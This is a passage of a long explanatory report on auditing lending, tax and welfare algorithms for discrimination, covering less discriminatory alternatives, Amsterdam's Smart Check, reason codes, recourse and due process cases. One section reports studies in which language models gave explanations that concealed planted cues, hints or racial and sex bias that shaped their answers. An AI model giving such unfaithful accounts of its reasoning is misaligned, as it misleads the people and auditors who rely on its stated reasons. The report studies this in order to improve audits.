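The guarantee covers only one training procedure, so a lender could prove that retraining its model is pointless without ever trying a different data source or a different target. The rule also requires knowing each person's group. Without that information, it certifies only that the *estimated* gap won't shrink much further.

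### Does any alternative exist?

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask more broadly whether any rule that uses the same information could do better. They count a rule as an LDA if it is no less accurate for each group than the current model, has no larger a gap, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. Model 2 fails this demanding definition because it makes 10 more errors in group A, even though it has the same overall accuracy as the current model and a much smaller gap.

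Many of the outcomes needed to answer this are missing because of the selective labels problem. The researchers therefore make the assumption most favorable to the current rule, that it was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. If another rule still performs better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose a programme refuses 100 applicants with similar files, and officials have checked 40 of them and found that 30 qualified. The method counts the 60 unchecked applicants as unqualified. Approving all 100 would then be right 30 times and wrong 70 times, so the method keeps the current rule. If officials had instead checked 80 and found that 60 qualified, approving all 100 would be right at least 60 times, so the current rule would be less accurate for these applicants however many of the other 20 qualified.

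When an alternative passes this test for both groups without a larger gap, the method constructs it. When none does, the data can't rule out that the current rule is the best available. The method requires some known outcomes for every kind of applicant, both good and bad, so an agency that never checks anyone it refuses can't use it. Random checks of refused applicants would supply the missing outcomes.

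A second version gives more precise answers by assuming that people with known outcomes are typical of everyone with the same recorded data. It gives extra weight to known cases of the kinds officials rarely check. The assumption fails if officials choose whom to check based on something that isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview.

The work is preliminary. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, the software is unfinished, and the researchers are still working out how to allow for sampling error in the version that makes no assumption about missing outcomes.

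### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

US law is unclear about how much cost or lost effectiveness a firm must accept in a less discriminatory alternative. In its 2013 Fair Housing Act rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected the idea that an alternative must be "equally effective", as *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) recounts. In 2020 HUD said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". Hays and colleagues read the case law as a middle position, in which courts don't expect firms to bear significant costs but won't let them dismiss an alternative merely because it costs something.

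Lenders can point out that an equally accurate model may still cost them money. Suppose each default loses $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $1,000. Model 2 approves 30 more people who would default than the current model and 30 more who would repay. It is just as accurate but leaves the lender $120,000 worse off.

But a rule that allowed no loss of accuracy would let lenders reject good alternatives because of noise. With 2,000 test cases, each accuracy figure in the example has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, nearly the whole difference between models 2 and 3. Fagan similarly argues that comparatively small losses probably reflect differences in measurement technique. Fagan also suggests that lawmakers cap how strongly a model's variables may stand in for a protected attribute.

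*Algorithmic UDAP* raises the possibility of a fixed exchange rate, such as requiring disparity to fall by at least two points for each point of accuracy lost. Model 3 would pass easily because it reduces the current disparity by 14 points and loses 2 points of accuracy. A fixed rate would be predictable, but it would treat the first point of lost accuracy the same as the tenth, even though the tenth could put a lender out of business. A sensible rule would also limit the total loss of accuracy, and measure the loss in money where the lender can show it.

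### Is the search itself disparate treatment?

Comparing models by race requires race data, and some people argue that choosing a model this way is itself discrimination. In the example, model 2 approves 10 fewer people in group A than the current model does. Someone who would have been approved under the current model could argue that the lender dropped it because of the race of the people it approved. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-based university admissions, the Supreme Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well.

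Defenders of the search reply that model 2 doesn't use race as an input and treats any two people with the same file alike, and that nobody has a right to benefit from an earlier model's mistakes. They add that the third step of the legal test is whether another practice would cause less disparity, which a lender can't determine without comparing the groups. Fagan notes that universities may still recruit using race-neutral factors that correlate with race, and argues that what matters is whether another tool discriminates less, regardless of intent.

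The objection is strongest against setting a separate cut-off for each group, because that uses race in every decision. It has some force against a penalty in training, which lets race affect the weight of each variable. It is weakest when an analyst builds the candidate algorithms without race data and uses race only to compare them before anyone applies. Even in *Ricci*, the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it.

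Public agencies have more reason than lenders to be careful, because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds government bodies directly. An agency would be wise to search for less discriminatory alternatives before it uses a model, and to record what each would cost.

### Searching with estimated race

When an institution has only estimates of race, a search can shrink the estimated gap while leaving much of the real one. In the earlier example of 1,000 eligible applicants from one poor area, the true gap was 20 points and the weighted estimate was 5.7. The estimate was that large only because the algorithm approved people with the surnames more common in group A at a higher rate than other applicants.

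Now suppose a search finds a model that approves 76 percent of people with each kind of surname. The agency would estimate and report a gap of zero. But if the model still approves group A 20 points more often than group B among people with the same kind of surname, the real approval rates are 86 percent for group A and 71.7 percent for group B. The real gap has fallen only from 20 points to 14.3.

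This risk is built into the search, which can lower the weighted estimate either by closing the true gap or by finding a model that treats people of different races more differently when their estimated race probabilities are the same. The estimate alone doesn't show which happened.

A small sample of people whose race is known can prevent this. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) train the model under three conditions. The linear estimate of the gap must stay below a target, such as 5 points, and the two covariances that determine whether this estimate is an upper limit must both be positive in the sample. The true gap should then be below the target too. They repeat the training with the signs reversed and keep the more accurate model.

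They tested this by predicting which Florida voters would turn out, using 150,000 records and revealing the race of only 1,500 people. Without a limit on the gap between Black and other voters, it was as large as 29 points, depending on the measure. The method met its target in all 12 settings, while three rival methods met it only once in total. One of those rivals, training on the 1,500 people alone, never met it. Reducing the gap made predictions much less accurate, though often no less accurate than those of the rival methods.

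An aid agency could try the same if it had a representative sample. But if refused applicants in one group are less willing to state their race, the sample's covariances can be wrong, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### What an aid programme can change

If a statute grants a benefit to everyone with an income below $1,500 a month, only the legislature can replace that limit with a less discriminatory one. Using a model that approved people at $1,600 to close a gap between groups would break the law. The agency can still search for less discriminatory alternatives in everything it does to apply the limit, including how it finds out someone's income, which claims it checks and how many.

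The data source is often the best place to start. A hospital that estimates income from credit files could test whether food aid enrolment or wage records would identify as many eligible patients with smaller racial differences. An agency can also keep its risk score and raise the cut-off for checking a claim. Suppose it checks the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, and finds 200 false claims in the top 500 and 60 in the next 500. Checking only the top 500 would spare 440 honest claimants a check and miss 60 false claims.

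The search should cover the whole process. Dropping type of education from the Dutch student grant score would have been an easy improvement, but it wouldn't have changed how employees chose whom to visit, which is where most of the gap arose.

Aid programmes also have no agreed way to weigh one kind of error against the other. Suppose the three models in the table decide on food aid instead of loans, so that "would repay" becomes "qualifies". Compared with the current model, model 2 gives aid to 30 more households that don't qualify and refuses 30 fewer that do. A lender would lose money by switching to model 2, but an aid programme should welcome the change if refusing a hungry household is even slightly worse than feeding one whose income is a little too high.

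Model 3 is a harder choice. It refuses 175 eligible households, the same number as model 2, but spreads the refusals more evenly between the groups. Model 2 refuses 13 percent of the eligible households in group A and 19 percent in group B, while model 3 refuses 15 and 17 percent. But model 3 also pays 40 more households that don't qualify. No market price determines whether the more even refusals are worth the extra payments, and an agency that simply picks the most accurate model implicitly gives both kinds of error equal weight.

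The people who bear the errors may also object to using an algorithm at all, even a less discriminatory one. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which benefit recipients remained opposed to AI in welfare decisions even when offered a right of appeal. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

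Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. In 2019 it began work on Smart Check, which was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to investigate, and to flag fewer people while finding a larger share of real errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts and paid for an outside review. The city chose a type of model that shows how each variable affects the score, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

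The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. City officials admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city gave journalists detailed results by group but not individual records, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out several ways of comparing them. These are the figures for the first version of the model:

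| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is practical because it only requires checking the people the model flagged, but it understates the gap for honest applicants. Foreign nationals were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely among people with nothing to investigate. If the city had cut the foreign nationals' figure in the second row to 13.7 percent, an honest foreign applicant would still have had about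 a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for an honest Dutch applicant.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. A common method gives each case a weight equal to the expected number divided by the actual one:

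| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Not worth investigating | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

The model then learns from data in which nationality and outcome appear unrelated. Amsterdam moved the weights in the same directions. In tests on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city hadn't checked for that.

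In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Dutch nationals were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men.

A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of people flagged, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal. The model was trained on people whom caseworkers already suspected, then used on all applicants. A search for a less discriminatory alternative runs the same risk, because it also picks the model with the smallest gap in old data. A trial on a sample of all applicants, with no consequences for them, should come before any live use.

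The city ended the project in November 2023 after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the outside review. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, lists it as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot's results contradicted this for gender and nationality.

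An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the model from the start, arguing in 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fixing the disparity for migrants as a whole could still leave a gap for migrant women. The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the case for stopping was stronger. The model had failed at its main task as well as on fairness, so there was no benefit to justify the remaining risk.

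### Predicting how much instead of whether

Changing what a model predicts can achieve more than adjusting a model that predicts the wrong thing. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90 percent chance of owing an extra $500 and another has a 30 percent chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts *whether* people owe more tax ranks the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts *how much* more they owe ranks the second higher, because the expected amounts are $450 and $6,000.

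Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two approaches using the same random audits from 2010 to 2014 as the later study of racial gaps. They looked at income, not race. Each model selected 0.644 percent of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time. They also tried adding fairness conditions to the model that predicted whether people owed at least $200:

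| Model predicts | Added condition | Tax found per year | Audits finding under $200 | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is owed | None | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Whether tax is owed | Equal audit rates at all incomes | $2.8 billion | 8.0% | $70 million |
| Whether tax is owed | Equal chance of catching underpayers at all incomes | $0.7 billion | 12.4% | $150 million |
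| Whether tax is owed | Audit rate may not fall as income rises | $3.0 billion | 4.0% | $100 million |
| How much is owed | None | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |

The first model was very good at finding people who owed something, but it selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes for audit. Even without any fairness condition, predicting the amount owed shifted audits strongly towards people with high incomes and found more than three times as much tax. In the simulations by race described earlier, a similar change of target also reversed the racial gap.

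The second and third rows show how a fairness condition can fail when an agency selects very few people. The software equalised the model's predictions across all taxpayers, but the agency audits only those at the top of the list, where the rates remained unequal. An analyst should apply the condition to the final selection, as in the fourth row.

Predicting the amount owed raised staff costs sixfold, and nearly a quarter of the audits reached people who owed little or nothing. If the agency instead chose audits by the money they brought in per dollar of staff time, it would go back to auditing almost only people with lower incomes, even with a model that predicts amounts, because they can be audited by letter, which is cheap.

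A benefits office could make the same change and rank claims by expected overpayment instead of the chance of any mistake. This would spare people with small errors in their paperwork. The effect on a racial gap would depend on who receives the large overpayments, so the office would have to test it.

### Random checks, caseworkers or no checks

An agency could also drop the model and choose whom to check at random. Everyone would then have the same chance of a check, and any gap between groups in who is picked would be due to luck. But random checks find less fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions' model for Universal Credit advances is 2.9 times as good as chance at finding it, so random selection would catch about a third as many fraudulent requests with the same number of checks.

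If the department chose requests at random and still caught as much fraud, non-UK nationals would face more checks than they do now. It would have to stop at least 2.9 times the share of requests it now stops among UK nationals, whereas the model stops non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the UK rate. Random selection is fairer to them only if the department accepts catching less fraud. That choice is easy where a model barely beats chance, as may have been the case with the Dutch student score. Elsewhere, an agency can select some of its checks at random, which also helps it find fraud the model misses.

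Going back to human judgement doesn't remove bias either. In Amsterdam's own tests, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Those caseworkers took over again when the city dropped the model, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, called "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. An auditor should test caseworkers the same way as a model.

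Some critics would rather reduce the need for checks. Hilde Weerts, the first author of a paper on Fairlearn, told the Eindhoven university news site Cursor (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*) that it might be better to prevent fraud and deal with the deeper causes of discrimination than to apply "some optimization on top". She finds it hard to say whether governments should use fraud algorithms at all. De Zwart would instead use the technology to look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake by such a model could leave someone without an offer of help, but it wouldn't trigger an investigation.

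## What do the stated reasons for a refusal reveal about discrimination?

Most people who get an unfavorable decision can't see the model, other people's files or the results by group. US lenders must send refused applicants a letter giving the reasons. The letter can help someone spot an incorrect record, but it is much weaker evidence of a gap between groups. Many aid decisions come with no reasons.

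### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain the applicant's right to ask for them. *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, quotes a passage of the regulation under which citing "internal standards" or a score below the pass mark is not enough.

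The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must list every main reason, even one that looks odd, such as "age of automobile". But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If a lender uses both a score and an employee's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

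Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist. Under an appendix to the Federal Reserve's parallel regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ticking the closest item doesn't satisfy the rule if that item isn't the real reason. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB had applied these rules to complex models in two guidance documents. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist when none of its reasons fit.

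The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still lists them as withdrawn. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this reduces the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but did not single out these two circulars.

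A lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, although the CFPB is now less likely to check that it does. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), pointed out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official interpretations. When the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in April 2026, it left the section on refusal notices alone, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

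### How a score becomes a list of reasons

To choose the reasons, a lender compares the applicant's result on each factor with that of a reference applicant. In a model that adds up weighted factors, the contribution of factor j is:

wⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

Here w is the factor's weight, x is the applicant's value and r is the reference value. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's total score and the reference total, and the factors with the most negative contributions become the stated reasons.

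The CFPB accepts two references. One is the average for all applicants, and the other is the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Here are both for an invented lender with a pass mark of 60 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants | Difference | Just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | **−10** | 21 | −1 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 14 | **−8** | 8 | −2 |
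| Card balances | 8 | 15 | −7 | 14 | **−6** |
| Income | 9 | 13 | −4 | 13 | **−4** |
| Time at address | 5 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **48** | **78** | **−30** | **61** | **−13** |

If the lender gives two reasons and uses all applicants as the reference, the letter will list payment history and length of credit history. If it uses applicants who barely passed, the letter will list card balances and income. The applicant, the model and the decision are the same, and both letters are lawful. With four reasons, the two letters would list the same factors in a different order, but only because this scorecard has just five. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the two letters could have none of their four reasons in common.

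In many models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose the reference applicant scores 70. Giving her the real applicant's low income would lower her score to 60, and giving her the real applicant's low savings would lower it to 66, but giving her both would lower it to 40. If income changes first, it accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points. If it changes second, it accounts for 26. A common solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Income then accounts for 18 points and savings for 12. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed this into SHAP, a widely used method for explaining machine-learning models. Its results still depend on the choice of reference applicant.

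Correlated variables make the list less stable. Suppose the lender replaces payment history with two closely related factors, the number of late payments and the time since the last one, and the applicant loses 5 points on each compared with all applicants. Her score is still 48, but neither factor is now in the top two, so the letter will list length of credit history and card balances and won't mention late payments. A lender could avoid this by adding up the points lost on related factors before ranking them.

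Some versions of the Shapley calculation use the correlations between variables. If low income and low savings usually go together, these versions can attribute part of a low score to savings even when the model uses only income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue against this approach because nothing should be attributed to a variable that the model ignores. US credit law supports the same conclusion, since the stated reasons must relate only to factors that the lender scored.

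### A reason is not a remedy

A reason identifies what lowered the score, but people often read it as a remedy, a change that would reverse the decision. Suppose the applicant in the table gets the letter listing card balances and income, and improves both to the level of people who just passed. She gains 10 points, reaches 58, and is refused again. If clearing her card debt completely would earn 20 points instead of 8, that alone would take her past the 60 she needs, but she can't learn this from the letter.

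The other letter is even less help. She can't undo her late payments, and a longer credit history takes years.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) tested whether applicants refused by lending models could get approved by changing the factors that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, ranked highest. Often the applicants could not, a result the researchers call "reasons without recourse". They suggest ranking factors by the chance that changing one would lead to approval, which would also identify applicants who can't get approved whatever they change.

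Even a list of changes that would reverse the decision can mislead, because changing one thing affects others (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). For instance, someone who raises her income by moving to a better-paid job also resets her time with her employer to zero.

Side effects can help an applicant too. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance is at least $225,000. A woman with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If only one of the two changed, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if her balance rises by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her balance will then be $28,000.

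Advice on how to reverse a decision can be absurd when the decision is about aid, since a food aid office shouldn't suggest that a family earn less. A refused family needs to know whether the office has its facts right, so the most useful letter would give the recorded value and its source, such as "household size: 1, from a credit bureau". A family of four could correct that at once, whereas "income too high for household size" might not show them which fact was wrong.

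Colorado is moving towards this kind of notice for credit. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so they cover some decisions about people who already owe money.

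### Can a language model explain its own decision?

Anyone who has a scorecard's weights can recalculate the reasons for a refusal. A language model that reads case files can write a fluent explanation of its output, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced that output.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave arguments about the question to justify it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations of answers that followed such a planted cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

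Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

The most relevant test for an auditor concerns hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

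These models are all out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. But an agency can't assume this, and a plausible explanation in a case file is not evidence of what drove the decision. A better check is to change the fact given as the reason and run the file again. If the stated reason is a missing payslip, adding the payslip should change the result, and if it doesn't, the missing payslip was not the deciding reason.

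### Why one letter can't show disparate impact

Disparate impact is a difference between groups, so one person's refusal letter isn't enough to show it. If a Black applicant is refused because of a short credit history, she can't learn from her letter how many white applicants had equally short histories, or how many of them the lender approved. A white applicant refused for the same reason would get an identical letter.

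According to *FairCare Verification* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo on algorithms in Medicaid (the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes), civil rights enforcement still depends largely on individual complaints. But the harm from an algorithm often appears only as a statistical pattern, which a single patient can hardly detect or prove.

The institution, however, has all the letters. It can count how often each reason appears in each group, using estimates of race if it has no records. Here are the results for an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from each group, using each refused applicant's top reason:

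| Top reason | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| Card balances | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| **All refusals** | **200** | **350** | **150** |

The gap in refusals is 15 percentage points, and 10 of those points come from people whose top stated reason for refusal was a short credit history. An analyst looking for a less discriminatory alternative would start with that reason, perhaps by testing whether rent payments could substitute for a credit history.

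The analyst should divide the number of refusals for each reason by the number of applicants in the group, not by the number of refusals. The lender refused slightly more people in group B than in group A because of payment history, but that reason looks like a bigger problem for group A because it accounts for 40 percent of refusals there and 26 percent in group B.

### What the counts leave out

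Even a correct table doesn't show how many decisions a variable changed. Some of the 140 people in group B with short credit histories also had low incomes and large card balances, and would have been refused anyway. To find out, the analyst can give everyone the same points for length of credit history and run the model again. Suppose refusals then fall to 185 in group A and 290 in group B. The gap is now 10.5 points, so the variable accounted for 4.5 points of the original gap, not 10.

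The counts also depend on the choice of reference and on how the lender groups related variables, just as a single letter does. An analyst who has the model can avoid the choice of reference by comparing average contributions. For a model that adds up weighted factors, the difference between groups is:

wⱼ × (average xⱼ in group A − average xⱼ in group B)

The reference value r cancels out, so if group A averages 16 points for length of credit history and group B averages 11, that factor accounts for 5 points of the gap in average scores. This explains the gap in scores but not the gap in approvals, because losing 5 points changes the decision only for people near the pass mark.

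Estimating race adds an error that can change the ranking of the variables. Suppose two factors each add 5 points to the true gap in refusals. The first varies only between neighbourhoods and affects neighbours of different races equally, so the weighted estimator from the earlier sections recovers all 5 points. The second affects group B by the same amount in every neighbourhood. With the weakly informative surnames in the earlier example of a poor area, the estimator would recover only 29 percent of that effect, about 1.5 points. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the first factor matters more than three times as much as the second.

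A table of reasons doesn't show whether the use of a variable is justified. A short credit history may predict default well enough to justify its use in lending, but a hospital would need a different justification for using it in a charity care score, because patients who have never borrowed may be the ones who most need help.

### Notice and a hearing for public benefits

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare and ruled that New York could not stop someone's payments without first holding a hearing. The recipient must get timely notice that gives the reasons, a chance to present her case in person and question the witnesses against her, and an impartial decision maker who explains the result and the evidence behind it.

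A welfare office must in some ways justify its decisions more fully than a lender, which may send its reason codes after the decision and doesn't have to show evidence or listen to a reply. The welfare office has to explain a cut before it happens and be ready to defend the facts. Medicaid rules also require the notice to identify the regulation that supports the decision, so the recipient can check whether the agency has applied it correctly.

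The constitutional right to due process has limits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided that how much process is due depends on what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost of those safeguards to the government. It allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, provided one was available afterwards. The Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional right as people already receiving a benefit, although many programmes' laws give applicants a hearing anyway. The constitutional duty doesn't normally apply to private hospitals.

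A hearing is useful only if the person can challenge what went wrong. South African grant applicants could appeal but not submit new evidence, and an American who gets a number from an algorithm may not know what to challenge.

### Arkansas: hours of care from a formula

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm, which used about 60 items from an assessment to put people into categories, each with a set number of hours.

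*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and to eat. An algorithm cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32. Neither the nurse who assessed her nor anyone else Dobbs asked could explain why.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of some of those affected. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In May 2018, a state judge in a separate case ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not properly informed the public before adopting it.

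The lawsuits also forced the state to examine how the algorithm worked, which revealed mistakes that no letter had mentioned. The software vendor had used a version that did not account for diabetes properly. The algorithm also miscoded cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

Neither court compared outcomes between groups, but the cerebral palsy error burdened people with a particular disability. The lawyers found it without statistics on any protected attribute, because someone had to explain the calculation step by step. A letter giving "assessment score" as the reason would have hidden the error.

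### Michigan: accused without the evidence

Michigan's unemployment system treated data discrepancies as fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could detect a discrepancy, send the claimant a questionnaire, issue a finding of fraud, and demand repayment without an employee reviewing the case.

Some false accusations came from the way the system handled wages. Employers reported earnings for a whole quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in January and February, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in March. Averaged over 13 weeks, her pay would appear as $500 a week, even in March, when she had no work.

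The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why the system had flagged them. They had ten days to reply. Many never saw the questionnaire because the agency had posted it to online accounts they no longer used. The system treated a missing reply as a reason to find fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, and the state collected it by seizing tax refunds and wages.

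If the notice had listed the weekly earnings and the employer who reported them, the woman in the example could have seen the mistake immediately. Requiring those details is stricter than requiring a reason code. The code "unreported earnings" would have been specific and accurately described the factor the system used, but it would not have shown her where the $500 came from.

Under a 2017 settlement of a federal case, the state agreed to review fraud findings from this period. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whose property the agency had seized without due process could sue the state for damages. Later that year, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. As in Arkansas, the claimants did not have to show that the system treated one group worse than another.

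### When nobody gives a reason

Notice and hearing rights usually begin when an agency refuses, cuts or reclaims a benefit. Being selected for a check normally doesn't trigger them, even if the check delays payment or involves a visit from an inspector. For Universal Credit advances in Britain, even the employee who handles a flagged request can't see that a model selected it, so the employee couldn't tell the claimant why it was selected.

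When a hospital uses software to screen patients for presumptive eligibility, a patient whom the software misses may get only the ordinary bill and a general notice that financial help exists. She doesn't learn that the software calculated a score, or that it counted one person in her household instead of four. If a US non-profit hospital gives a presumptive discount that is less than its most generous one, tax rules require it to explain the basis for the discount before it pursues the patient for the rest through measures such as a lawsuit. A patient who got no discount has no such explanation to check for errors.

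In both situations, people can't complain about a decision they don't know about, so an audit has to start from the institution's full list of everyone it scored.

### The case for keeping fraud criteria secret

Fraud units argue that explaining why they checked someone would help others avoid detection. If claimants know that requests under £300 are never checked, dishonest ones will ask for £299. Even reasons given to one person at a time can reveal the rules, since an organised group could submit many false claims and compare the replies. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential for similar reasons.

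The argument that secrecy prevents gaming is stronger for inputs that people can change. A Dutch student who planned to register a false address could have lowered her risk score by choosing one further from her parents. Being older would also have lowered her score, but she could not change her age. Secrecy also protects less when an agency can verify an answer or picks some claims at random, because claimants cannot influence a random selection.

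The gaming argument is an even weaker reason to withhold a model from auditors and courts, because they can examine it without publishing it. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Without the model and indicators, the court could not check whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate, and it noted that people did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them.

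Idaho argued instead that the formula it used to set care budgets for disabled residents was a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose the formula, which turned out to rest on unreliable data, and ruled in 2016 that the formula violated due process. The state could not have been worried about people gaming the formula, since it had claimed to be protecting commercial property.

A fraud unit could keep its weights and cut-offs confidential and still record a reason code each time it flags someone. It could give an auditor the counts by group immediately, and tell each person which records it relied on once the check is over. The person needs this information at that point to correct mistakes, and a fraudster would gain little from learning that an employer had misreported someone's wages.

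## Who has to run such audits, and what does the law now require or forbid?

US lenders test their models for discrimination mainly because government examiners ask for the results. Aid programmes rarely face such examinations. Since 2025, the US government has been withdrawing the rules that provided much of the legal reason for these tests. European law still forbids unjustified disparate impact, but it also makes it hard to hold the ethnic data needed to measure that impact.

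### How lenders test their models

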